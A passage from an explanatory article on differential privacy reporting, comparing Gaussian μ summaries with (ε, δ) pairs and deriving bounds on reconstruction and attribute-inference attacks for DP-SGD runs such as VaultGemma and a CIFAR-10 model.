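Some mechanisms have no good Gaussian summary at any noise level. If we know only that a mechanism satisfies pure differential privacy (δ = 0), the smallest valid μ is −2Φ⁻¹(1/(e^ε + 1)). For randomised response with ε = 1, this gives μ = 1.23 and a regret of about 0.058. The fit is worst at low false positive rates. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true limit on the attacker's true positive rate is 0.27%, but the Gaussian curve puts it at 3.2%.

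A mechanism for which we know only one (ε, δ) pair with δ > 0 has no finite μ, because the pair's curve starts at 1 − δ, while every Gaussian curve starts at 1. Any mechanism that sometimes publishes a record outright also has no finite μ.

Nobody has worked out the full curve for other methods, including report-noisy-max, which adds noise to several scores and announces only the winner, and smooth sensitivity, which adapts the noise to the dataset. In all these cases, Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing the tightest guarantee available, such as a table of the profile or the curve, in addition to ε at a fixed δ.

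### Whether to keep reporting ε and δ

*(ε, δ) Considered Harmful*, an early version of their paper, urged researchers to stop using ε at a fixed δ as the standard, mainly because values of ε at different δ aren't comparable. For Gaussian noise, ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, because its μ is lower (1.26 versus 1.31). Authors often set δ according to the size of the dataset, so the problem arises when someone compares runs on different datasets.

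The (ε, δ) pair is still worth reporting because it applies to every differentially private mechanism, including those with no known curve. A tiny δ also directly limits the chance of a catastrophic failure, and Kulynych and colleagues themselves recommend the standard procedure for mechanisms that can fail in this way. Existing papers and privacy policies use ε, so a new result without it would be hard to compare with them. For a run like VaultGemma's, the pair also describes the far tail, which a few points from the middle of the curve would miss.

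DP-SGD's noise rules out that kind of failure, because its exact trade-off curve starts at f(0) = 1. The full curve also takes little compute, and the (ε, δ) pair is only one point of the privacy profile the curve comes from. These are good reasons not to publish the pair alone, but they give little reason to leave it out when μ is also reported. For DP-SGD, a report could give μ and the regret when the fit is good, a short table of error rates when it isn't, and ε at a stated δ in either case.

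The report should also include q, σ, T and the method of drawing batches, so that anyone can recompute the curve. It must also define what counts as a record. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, but a document could enter the training mixture up to seven times and span several sequences. Neither the published ε nor any curve computed from the same settings directly limits what the model reveals about a whole document or its author.

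### Attribute inference and reconstruction

The curve also limits the risk that a model reveals what a person's record contains, which many people would worry about more than whether it reveals their presence. We can turn an attack that tries to reconstruct a record z from a trained model into a membership test by declaring z present whenever the reconstruction matches it.

If z was in the training data, the test's true positive rate is the attack's success rate. If z was absent, the model contains no information that came from z, and the false positive rate is the chance b of a match anyway. No test can beat the trade-off curve, so

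success rate ≤ 1 − f(b).

The bound survives averaging over many possible records because 1 − f is concave. Gomez and colleagues report that it also covers attribute inference, where the attacker knows part of a record and guesses the rest, and singling out, where the attacker looks for a description that fits exactly one person. For the CIFAR-10 run, the Gaussian curve with μ = 1.57 gives these limits:

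| Chance of success without the record's influence | Highest chance with the trained model |
|---|---|
| 50% (a yes-or-no attribute) | 94% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 1% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 6.4% |
| 0.0001% | 0.07% |

The run guarantees little protection for a yes-or-no attribute, but it makes reconstructing a hard-to-guess record very unlikely. In the last row, even the conventional pair gives a useful limit of 0.17%.

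The starting chance b must account for whatever the attacker could learn from other people's records. If a model shows that a disease is common in some occupation, the attacker can guess that a member of that occupation has it, whether or not that person's record was in the data. Differential privacy doesn't prevent such inferences, and they raise b.

To test a practical form of reconstruction, Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from each of roughly a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It produced no exact or approximate copies, while every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy produced some. The result fits the computed guarantee, but the experiment tested only one attack, while the curve covers all of them.

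Microsoft's *DP-SGD Calculator*, an online research prototype, sets the noise according to resistance to membership inference. It uses a measure based on advantage, so the warning about low false positive rates applies here too. The general bound can be pessimistic for attribute inference because it assumes the worst possible data. A separate Microsoft tool estimates attribute inference risk from the actual training set. Its estimate can justify less noise when membership isn't sensitive, but it holds only for that dataset.
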